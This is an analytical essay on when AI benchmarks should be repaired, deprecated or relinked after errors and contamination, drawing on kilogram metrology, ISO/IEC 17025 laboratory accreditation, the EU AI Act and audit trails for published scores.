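San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds because they want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents and community norms building up over time. That is sensible for obsolete tasks, since obsolescence can't be measured in percentage points. For errors and contamination, it leaves the hardest part of the decision open. In August 2025, one reviewer following the criteria could have called SWE-bench Verified contaminated, and another could have called it good enough.

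A threshold for repairing or withdrawing a benchmark can come from the decision its score supports. The buyer in the uncertainty budget could tolerate about 2.4 points of drift. On MMLU, wrong answer keys in 2.9% of questions would lower the score of a model that truly answers 90% correctly by up to 2.6 points. That is near the buyer's limit, and the keys are easy to correct. On SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks would lower the score of a model that could solve 90% of properly tested tasks by about 15 points, so the benchmark was unusable for that buyer from the day it was released.

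San Joaquin and colleagues propose deprecating a benchmark in three phases. In the *assessment*, the benchmark's creators or an outside body regularly review saturation, published criticism and user feedback, and decide between partial and full deprecation. A *report* then gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternative and advice on interpreting past results. Finally, a *notification* is published through the channels that first published the benchmark, with a visible mark like the one on a retracted article, and is sent directly to the heaviest users. San Joaquin and colleagues also propose official lists of deprecated benchmarks, which would need someone with the authority to issue them.

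They suggest that a contaminated benchmark may need only partial deprecation, since its creators can remove the leaked data. This works when someone knows which items leaked, as with a single published file. Removing leaked items wouldn't have fixed SWE-bench Verified, because all its tasks came from public code and a model that can't recite a fix may still have seen it.

Their partly fictional sample report shows that a replacement can be short-lived. It retires the flawed tasks in the original SWE-bench, effective November 2025, and directs users to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months later.

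### Linking the old scale to the new one

Replacing a benchmark breaks the time series of scores unless someone connects the old and new scales. Metrologists faced this problem when they replaced the kilogram prototype in 2019. For years beforehand, laboratories used the prototype's kilogram to measure the Planck constant, on which the new definition is based. They then fixed the constant's value so that the kilogram stayed the same size. The prototype, previously 1 kg exactly by definition, still had a mass of 1 kg on the day of the change, but with an uncertainty of about 10 µg.

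If the BIPM had not found the 35 µg error in its working standards before the kilogram was redefined, laboratories could have built the error into the new definition. An evaluator should likewise remove known defects and leaks from the old benchmark before using it to calibrate a new one.

The simplest way to link old and new scores is to run both benchmarks on the same models during a period of overlap. San Joaquin and colleagues note that this is easier than replacing a training dataset, because a new benchmark can be run on existing models straight away. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old benchmark and 30%, 42% and 54% on the new one. Each old point then corresponds to 1.2 new points. This straight-line conversion works only in the middle of the scale, because a later model that scores 80% on the new benchmark would get an old score of 102%, which is impossible.

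A common scale avoids this by using an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used this approach in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which they call an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together. Epoch AI continues the work with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a single scale for comparing models over time.

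An invented example with α = 1 shows how the link works. If the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a model that scores 73% on it has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 27% on the new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty must be 2. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of 2, and the curve predicts a score of 88% for it on the old benchmark, which it never took.

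Linking the two benchmarks this way depends entirely on the model that took both. Suppose leaked answers had raised its old score from 73% to 80%. Its estimated capability would be 1.39 and the new benchmark's estimated difficulty 2.39, both 0.39 too high. Every later model's capability would then be overstated by 0.39, even if it wasn't trained on the leaked answers, much as the BIPM's customers inherited the error in its worn kilogram standards. Using several linking models from different companies can reduce the risk, preferably ones whose training ended before the old answers leaked.

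Checking that model rankings still agree won't reveal an error in the distances between models' scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a common scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI falls for a given level of quality. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which roughly halves the price annually. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination kept the rankings almost identical, with an agreement of 0.998, but moved the estimate by 0.49 log points a year. The exclusion had changed the distances between models on the scale, and a time series depends on those distances.

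### The Artificial Analysis index in October 2026

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, and its version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026. Frequent changes keep the tests relevant but make scores hard to compare. When the company removed GPQA Diamond as saturated in September, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

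The largest change came on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5. It removed three tests outright: GDPval-AA (office work), SciCode, and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). The weights of the new version compare with version 4.3 as follows:

| Origin | Tests in version 5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 35% |
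| Revised versions of earlier tests | AA-Omniscience v1.1, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 subset | 35% |
| New | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 30% |

Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. FrontierCode also addresses METR's complaint about SWE-bench Verified by grading a change on whether a maintainer would merge it.

Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to ninth after the update, and from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Pearl connects the fall to the private questions, which make it harder to train for the test, but also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority.

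The published scores favour Hsu's explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond (weighted 10%) and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (weighted 15%). Those two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points, and neither is private. Developers had had little time to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science, which was new, but HLE-Diamond is a refined version of a test that had long been public. Much of Kimi's fall therefore seems to come from a change in the subjects tested.

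The kilogram is a poor model here. Redefining it could not change which of two weights was heavier, because the old and new definitions concern the same quantity. A new benchmark covers different tasks, so a single conversion may not suit every model. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's gap doubled from 10 to 20. A linear conversion would widen both gaps by the same percentage, so it could not account for increases of 45% and 100%.

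Alongside version 5 of its main index, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Separating the two is a good idea because the main index can change its tests whenever they stop being useful, while the Progress Index can use overlapping results to keep a longer record. The uncertainty in that record should grow with each link between old and new tests.

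### Marking and re-examining past scores

The treatment of old scores should follow the cause, because a defect affects every score and a leak only some.

| Problem | Past scores affected | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys or faulty tests | All | Regrade stored answers and publish them under a new version number |
| Public leak with a known date | Models trained after the leak | Keep earlier scores and mark later ones as possibly inflated |
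| Accident in one model's training | That model's | Withdraw the score and give the reason |
| New test software or settings | All earlier ones | Rerun key models and chart the two versions separately |
| Saturation | None | Keep the scores and say that they no longer separate the leaders |

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but keeps its results available. In February 2026, it upgraded the software that lets models work on the tasks, and scores improved significantly. It changed the version number to 2.0.0, retested key models and left older results out of the default chart. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken better software for better models. Epoch AI also logs small changes that it doesn't expect to affect scores, so that someone can later check whether they did.

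Artificial Analysis marks old tests as "superseded" or "retired" on its methodology page. Readers can tell from these labels not to expect new results, but not whether the old ones are still accurate. For example, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 are both "retired", but the label doesn't show whether their questions had leaked or had just become too easy. Adding a short reason and a date to each label would fix this.

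In two sample reports, San Joaquin and colleagues treat past scores differently. They declare old results on the original SWE-bench invalid for comparison, but for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, they tell users to exclude the faulty tasks and reassess the models. Reassessment is better wherever the models' answers to individual tasks survive, because it keeps a usable record of models that companies may since have withdrawn. Evaluators should therefore store every answer along with the benchmark version, the test settings and the end date of the model's training.

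Some decisions based on old scores also need review, which accredited laboratories have a duty to do when they find faulty work. It makes sense to start with decisions where the gap between scores was smaller than the correction. If regrading can move a score by 3 points, a company that chose between models scoring 80% and 78% should check again, but one that chose between 80% and 50% doesn't need to.

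Which past scores to re-examine first also depends on whether the error raised or lowered them. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which mostly hurts buyers. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer that used a low score as evidence that a model couldn't work autonomously may have underestimated the risk. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified in its risk assessments, so the low scores on that benchmark are the ones to re-examine first.

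## Who enforces a limit: accreditation and its missing counterpart in AI

A calibration laboratory that discovers a faulty weight must review the results it obtained with that weight, even if this is expensive and embarrassing. An international standard requires this review, and outside assessors visit to check that the laboratory complies. AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves whether to retire a benchmark or revisit its old scores. In July 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues wrote that no regulation required anyone to reassess whether a benchmark was still valid. Accreditation could serve as a model, though regulators generally do not set expiry dates for weights.

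### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually called ISO/IEC 17025, applies to laboratories of any size. IECEx, a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, sets out the requirements clause by clause in its *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018). The table lists the requirements that matter most for use limits, each with a possible counterpart for benchmarks.

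| Clause | What the laboratory must do | Possible counterpart for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.4 | Check equipment before it enters or re-enters service | Inspect a sample of items before the first scores |
| 6.4.7 | Run a calibration programme and adjust it as needed | Schedule drift checks and revise the schedule |
| 6.4.8 | Mark equipment so that users can see its calibration status or period of validity | Show the last check and the next due date beside each score |
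| 6.4.9 | Take suspect equipment out of service and examine the effect of the fault | Stop publishing scores and investigate |
| 6.4.10 | Follow a procedure for any checks needed between calibrations | Test new models on reserved items |
| 6.4.13 | Keep records of calibrations, repairs, damage and due dates or intervals | Keep records of versions, leaks and corrections |
| 7.10 | Assess the effect of faulty work on earlier results, and recall work if necessary | Re-examine old scores and notify users |

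These clauses don't specify a number of months or hours. Clause 6.4.8 covers equipment that needs calibration or has a defined period of validity, but leaves others to set that period. The standard doesn't require laboratories to count uses either. A laboratory that allows a lamp 100 burning hours between calibrations needs a log to prove that it kept to the limit, but only because it chose a limit in hours.

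### The laboratory chooses its own interval

The laboratory must also defend its choice of calibration interval. INAB, Ireland's national accreditation body, tells accredited organisations in its *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024) to base their intervals on an instrument's stability, purpose and usage. They should recalibrate before the instrument's accuracy is likely to change enough to matter, and shorten the interval if earlier results warrant it. INAB's assessors look for a cautiously short first interval and documented reviews of later ones.

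Other authorities also leave the decision to the laboratory. According to *Recommended Calibration Interval* (2010), NIST generally neither requires nor recommends a set interval, though a contract or regulation may impose one. The 2007 edition of the ILAC and OIML guidelines states that accreditation bodies are not responsible for teaching laboratories "how to run their business". The 2022 edition drops that remark but still lets each laboratory choose its own method.

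Even the laboratory that performs a calibration has little say in when the next one is due. Under clause 7.8.4.3, it may not recommend an interval on its certificate unless the customer has agreed. This makes sense, because the laboratory can't know whether the customer will use the weight every day or keep it in a drawer.

Some laws require regular recalibration, but they are exceptions. NIST's *Good Laboratory Practice for Periodic Recalibration of State Standards* (2019) notes that many US states must by law send their official standards to NIST periodically, under provisions based on a model law of 1911.

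A regulator that gave every AI benchmark an expiry date would therefore go further than laboratory accreditation does. If AI evaluation followed the laboratory model, an evaluator might propose to check a public benchmark every six months and after any known leak. The assessor would ask why she chose six months, what the last check found and whether she did it on time.

An evaluator who profits from a popular benchmark has a reason to propose a long interval. INAB's preference for short first intervals helps, since the evaluator then has to justify a longer one with results. This check works only if the assessor understands those results well enough to challenge them.

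### Why laboratories accept inspection

*Common pitfalls in ISO/IEC 17025 assessments*, from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, describes how assessors watch procedures, interview staff and read documents. Other accreditation bodies evaluate the body that employs the assessors under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Bodies that pass can join an arrangement to recognise one another's accreditations, so a customer abroad can accept a laboratory's results without reassessing the laboratory.

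ILAC used to run the recognition arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one for certification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both organisations and combined the two arrangements into one, according to its launch statement (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). Existing accreditations remain valid, and regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations.

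Accreditation gives laboratories a commercial reason to follow the rules, because a laboratory that loses it may lose customers who need results that others will accept. Benchmark evaluators would have the same incentive only if buyers, regulators or insurers started to ask for accredited scores. At present, a developer can get publicity on launch day with a score from its own test.

### An overdue weight

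Suppose a laboratory calibrates its working weight on 1 March 2025 and sets a 12-month interval. An assessor visits on 1 June 2026 and sees from the label that the weight is three months overdue. The laboratory uses it for ten certificates a month, so customers have received 30 certificates based on an overdue weight.

The laboratory has broken its own procedure, so clause 7.10 applies even though an overdue weight isn't necessarily wrong. The laboratory has to judge how serious the lapse is, decide whether to stop work and consider the effect on earlier results. It compares the weight with its reference standard and finds that the weight has lost 1 mg, within the 5 mg its procedure allows. The 30 certificates can stand, but the laboratory still has to find out why it missed the date and whether other standards are overdue.

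UKAS warns laboratories against answering a finding by saying that somebody made a mistake and will be more careful. In one of its examples, a technician recorded information incorrectly and the laboratory blamed human error, but the real cause was that staff had no time for the checks. If the laboratory with the overdue weight only tells its technician to read labels, another weight will probably be overdue at the next visit.

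Now suppose the weight has lost 20 mg. The loss may have begun long before the due date, because the weight was last shown to be sound in March 2025. The laboratory has to consider all 150 certificates it has issued in the 15 months since then. If the weight also passed a quick check on 1 April 2026 that could detect a 20 mg loss, only the 20 certificates issued since that check are in doubt. One benefit of checks between calibrations is therefore that they make recalls smaller.

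The laboratory then works out which customers an error of 20 mg would affect, notifies them and recalls their certificates. It also records who authorised work to resume.

### An expired benchmark

Imagine that an AI evaluator has adopted the same rules. She runs a private benchmark with 500 routine and 200 reserved items and compares the two sets every 12 months. The comparison was due on 1 March. When an assessor visits on 1 June, the evaluator still has not made it, and she has published scores for 30 more models.

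She stops adding scores and runs the overdue check. A leading model gets 81% on the routine items and 78% on the reserved ones. The 3-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the true drift could be anywhere from zero to about 10 points. Her procedure allows up to 2.4 points of drift, the most the buyer in the uncertainty budget could accept.

A comparison settled the matter for the weight within a morning, but it can't do so for the benchmark. Clause 6.4.9 of the standard keeps suspect equipment out of service until the laboratory has verified that it works correctly. If the assessor treats the unexplained gap as a questionable result, the evaluator has to show that the benchmark hasn't drifted before she resumes using it, and failing to prove that it has drifted isn't enough. Showing this would take thousands of items in each set.

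She could instead declare a tolerance of 10 points, and this result would barely pass. Clause 6.4.5 requires equipment to be accurate enough for its job, so she could then use the benchmark only to separate models whose scores are far apart. That would disappoint leaderboard readers, who mostly want to know which model is first, but 700 items can't support finer comparisons.

Checks between the annual comparisons would also help her less than they help the laboratory. A leak may inflate only some models' scores, so she would have to check each model separately and decide whether to withdraw its score.

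She also doesn't have a complete list of people to notify. A laboratory knows who received its certificates, whereas anyone may have read a public leaderboard and bought a model because of it. She can write to the companies that commissioned tests and mark the affected scores, but she can't withdraw a score from someone else's sales presentation.

### When a newer method replaces an older one

ISO/IEC 17025 treats a test method separately from the equipment used to carry it out. A benchmark is partly both. Its items and answer key resemble reference data, which the standard counts as equipment, while its prompts, software and scoring rule form a method. A method can go out of date even if the equipment has not worn out.

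Clause 7.2.1.3 requires a laboratory to use the latest valid version of a method unless that is inappropriate or impossible. Under clause 7.1.2, it must also tell customers when a method they request is outdated. In an example from UKAS, an assessor found a laboratory still using old test methods and consequently reporting the wrong specification limits to its customer.

European Accreditation, the regional association of national accreditation bodies, has published its laboratory committee's view of what should happen to withdrawn methods. The questioner wanted a common policy under which accreditation for them would normally end after a set time. The committee's answer, which is informational and not binding, is more flexible:

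- Laboratories should get a transition period to update their equipment and train their staff. If the organisation that issued the new version doesn't set one, the accreditation body should.
- A laboratory may continue with the old method if it has a clear reason, such as a running contract or a law that cites the old version, and its records show that the customer agreed.
- If a laboratory's accreditation covers only the old version, the published scope should clearly mark it as obsolete or superseded.

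The committee wanted accreditation bodies to set transition periods where none were specified, partly to prevent unfair competition between laboratories. AI developers could gain a similar unfair advantage from old benchmarks. If one developer reports results on a corrected version and another keeps using the leaked original because its model scores better on it, buyers may prefer the wrong model.

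The exceptions would be useful too. A buyer whose contract specifies a score on SWE-bench Verified could still ask for one if the evaluator explained the benchmark's problems and labelled the result as superseded. Researchers could keep running an old benchmark to extend a time series. But a standards laboratory usually learns that a method is out of date from the organisation that issued it, whereas a benchmark's creators may have moved to other work or may be a company that competes with the developers its retirement would affect.

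### Could an AI evaluator be accredited?

The wording of ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't exclude AI. It defines a laboratory as a body that performs testing, calibration or related sampling, and its list of equipment includes software. When measurements can't be traced to units such as the kilogram, clause 6.5.3 allows other references, including clearly described methods and consensus standards, if people accept that the results suit their intended use and suitable comparisons support them. A defined population of tasks might qualify, but somebody other than its creator would have to accept it.

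An evaluator who designs her own benchmark would also have to validate it under clause 7.2.2. The standard suggests techniques such as varying the test conditions to see how much the results change, or comparing the results with those of another validated method. BBQ, the bias test whose accuracy scores mostly track reasoning, might be hard to validate if an assessor asked for evidence that it measures bias. Validation could therefore catch some defects present from the start, which a use limit can't catch.

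Under clause 7.7.2, laboratories are to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can. This should be easier in AI than in most fields, because two evaluators can run identical copies of a benchmark on the same model. Such a comparison would quickly expose differences in prompts or software like those Desai and colleagues suspected when their rankings disagreed with HELM's. It wouldn't expose leaked answers, because they raise the score in both laboratories.

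Accreditation applies only to a stated range of work. A laboratory's accreditation for testing how accurately a system recognises faces doesn't cover its results on a programming benchmark. A buyer who sees "accredited AI laboratory" should check whether the published scope includes the test they care about, and which version of it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A benchmark with leaked answers arguably no longer reflects the state of the art. But the article doesn't set a period after which a benchmark stops being valid or require a log of its uses, so a developer could comply with a badly chosen retirement interval or none at all.

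Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for high-risk AI systems, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. National measurement laboratories could therefore have a role, but the article does not set up a system for inspecting how people use these methods.

### Lists of deprecated benchmarks

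San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the Commission's AI Office keep a list of benchmarks that developers should no longer use, concentrating on safety-critical subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The office would regularly review the benchmarks that companies cite for these risks, look at published criticism and evidence of contamination, and test models itself or consult experts where necessary. For less urgent or more specialised subjects, it could accredit outside organisations to do this work.

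After adding a benchmark to the list, the office would notify national authorities and the developers affected. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their published documentation by a deadline. Researchers and legal investigators could still use the benchmark with permission.

One of the paper's invented cases shows why an outside body might need this power. A university group has run out of money to maintain its test of whether models can help someone make controlled chemicals. A government safety institute asks the group to withdraw the test, receives no reply by its deadline, and then lists the test on its own. In another case, the matter is urgent, so the institute acts first and notifies the group afterwards. The group appeals and adds new compounds and data sources, and the institute directs users to the improved version.

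San Joaquin and colleagues would require a named contact, a timetable for appeals and a review board of independent experts. These safeguards matter because whoever keeps the list has considerable influence. For example, an official who wrongly removed a test on which one company did badly would help that company.

The proposal's legal basis is doubtful as it stands. Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods, although the paper reads it as a mandate for the AI Office to manage evaluations of high-risk models. Article 51 allows the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but that is a narrower task than managing evaluations. The AI Office could probably publish an advisory list under its existing role, but it would seem to need clearer authority to force companies to revise their documents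 whenever the list changed.

The paper also suggests that authorities could discourage old benchmarks by blocking access to models tested on them. This would be a mistake, because a developer might include an outdated score for continuity alongside several good ones. Marking the old score as superseded, as European accreditors recommend for old methods, would inform readers without punishing developers for disclosing it.

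Unlike accreditation, a list of failed benchmarks doesn't depend on evaluators volunteering for inspection, and it can include benchmarks that no longer have an active owner. But readers would learn only that a benchmark had failed, perhaps months after the damage began, and a benchmark's absence from the list would not show that anyone had checked it recently.

### An audit trail for every score

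In an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which needs no new law. He argues that the trail should accompany the score wherever it appears. It should record the checks and the second, cleaner score mentioned earlier, as well as what reviewers removed and how much uncertainty remains.

He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The presentation does not mention that the model may have memorised some of the tasks, or that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark. She needs that information next to the number, since she is unlikely to search for a technical post about it.

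Some developers already partly disclose memorisation. Ganhotra found that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic included a similar footnote for three versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. These notes are better than no disclosure, but readers can't tell from them how many points memorisation might be worth.

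He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it had built or vetted the test. Even the number of tasks would help. If there are 200, the 4.6-point improvement is about the size of one standard error and could easily be luck. If there are 5,000, it is about five standard errors. (Both figures treat the two models' errors as independent.)

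Ganhotra's list of contents doesn't include an expiry date or a count of uses, but an evaluator could easily add them. For the overdue benchmark above, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference tasks | Bug reports closed in 2025 in 200 named repositories |
| Version | 1.2, after removal of 14 faulty items |
| Last drift check | June 2026: gap of 3 points, standard error 3.4 |
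| Tolerance | 10 points |
| Next check due | December 2026, or immediately after a known leak |
| Scores returned | No more than five to each developer |
| Exposure | Four companies have received the routine items |

An engineering director could see from this record that the benchmark can't distinguish between two models that score 4 points apart. An assessor could compare each entry with the evaluator's files. Without an assessor, the record is only as reliable as the company that wrote it, and a company could fill in every line while leaving out a leak.

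### Would developers still choose the tests?

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little reason to give up benchmarks that make their models look good. Retiring one can invalidate earlier claims and complicate a company's publicity. A benchmark's creators may also resist, because their reputations depend on it. Accreditation would address part of this problem. Clause 4.1.3 forbids a laboratory from letting commercial pressure compromise its impartiality, and the next clause requires it to continually look for new risks to that impartiality, including those from ownership or funding.

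These rules govern how the laboratory runs a test, but they don't stop a developer from commissioning ten accredited tests and advertising the best two. The standard could even make selective reporting harder to detect, because clause 4.2.1 generally requires laboratories to keep customers' results confidential. The laboratory couldn't publish the other eight results without the customer's agreement or a legal requirement.

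Buyers can deal with this better than accreditors can. A large customer could specify in its contract which tests to use and how old their drift checks may be. A leaderboard could accept only developers who agree in advance to publish every result, which the confidentiality clause permits. Neither helps a small buyer who has to rely on what the developer announces.

### Counting uses of a public file

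No evaluator can prove that total use of a public benchmark has stayed below a limit, so an assessor should reject such a limit. The evaluator could instead defend retirement rules based on a calendar date and a comparison with reserved items, because she can show records of both.

A limit on use is enforceable for private items that run only through the benchmark maintainer's service. An assessor could compare her log with invoices, server records and published scores to look for runs she had not counted. But accreditation can let an assessor check only the laboratory's own conduct, so this comparison would not detect a developer who entered under several names, or an employee who copied the questions.

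### The risk of accrediting poor methods

Early accreditation might also give weak benchmarks an official status they don't deserve. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months. If accreditors had added that benchmark to laboratories' scopes in March 2026, customers might have kept requesting it after July because it was the accredited test. An assessor may also confirm that a laboratory follows its procedure without noticing that the procedure measures the wrong thing.

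European Accreditation's answers to other questions suggest a way to reduce this risk. A laboratory's scope can change during its accreditation, and the laboratory should apply to change it when one standard replaces another. Some scopes are flexible, meaning they describe a type of work the laboratory is competent to do instead of listing exact methods. An accreditor could approve an evaluator's ability to sample tasks, control access, measure drift and correct old scores, and let the evaluator replace individual benchmarks under its own procedures for this work.

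A flexible scope is less useful to customers who need to see a precise method, because a broad description makes it harder for them to know what the assessor examined. It also requires assessors who understand AI evaluation, just as INAB sends specialist calibration assessors to laboratories that calibrate their own equipment. Without that expertise, an assessor might accept a comparison on only 50 reserved items because the paperwork was complete.

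Record-keeping is the safest part to introduce first. Evaluators can start logging versions, exposures, individual answers and drift checks before anyone agrees on an accredited method, and they can use the records whichever benchmarks survive. Keeping these records would cost a small research group much less than a full assessment. Regulators could reserve accreditation for evaluators whose scores affect safety decisions or large contracts, where a wrong score could cost far more than an inspection.
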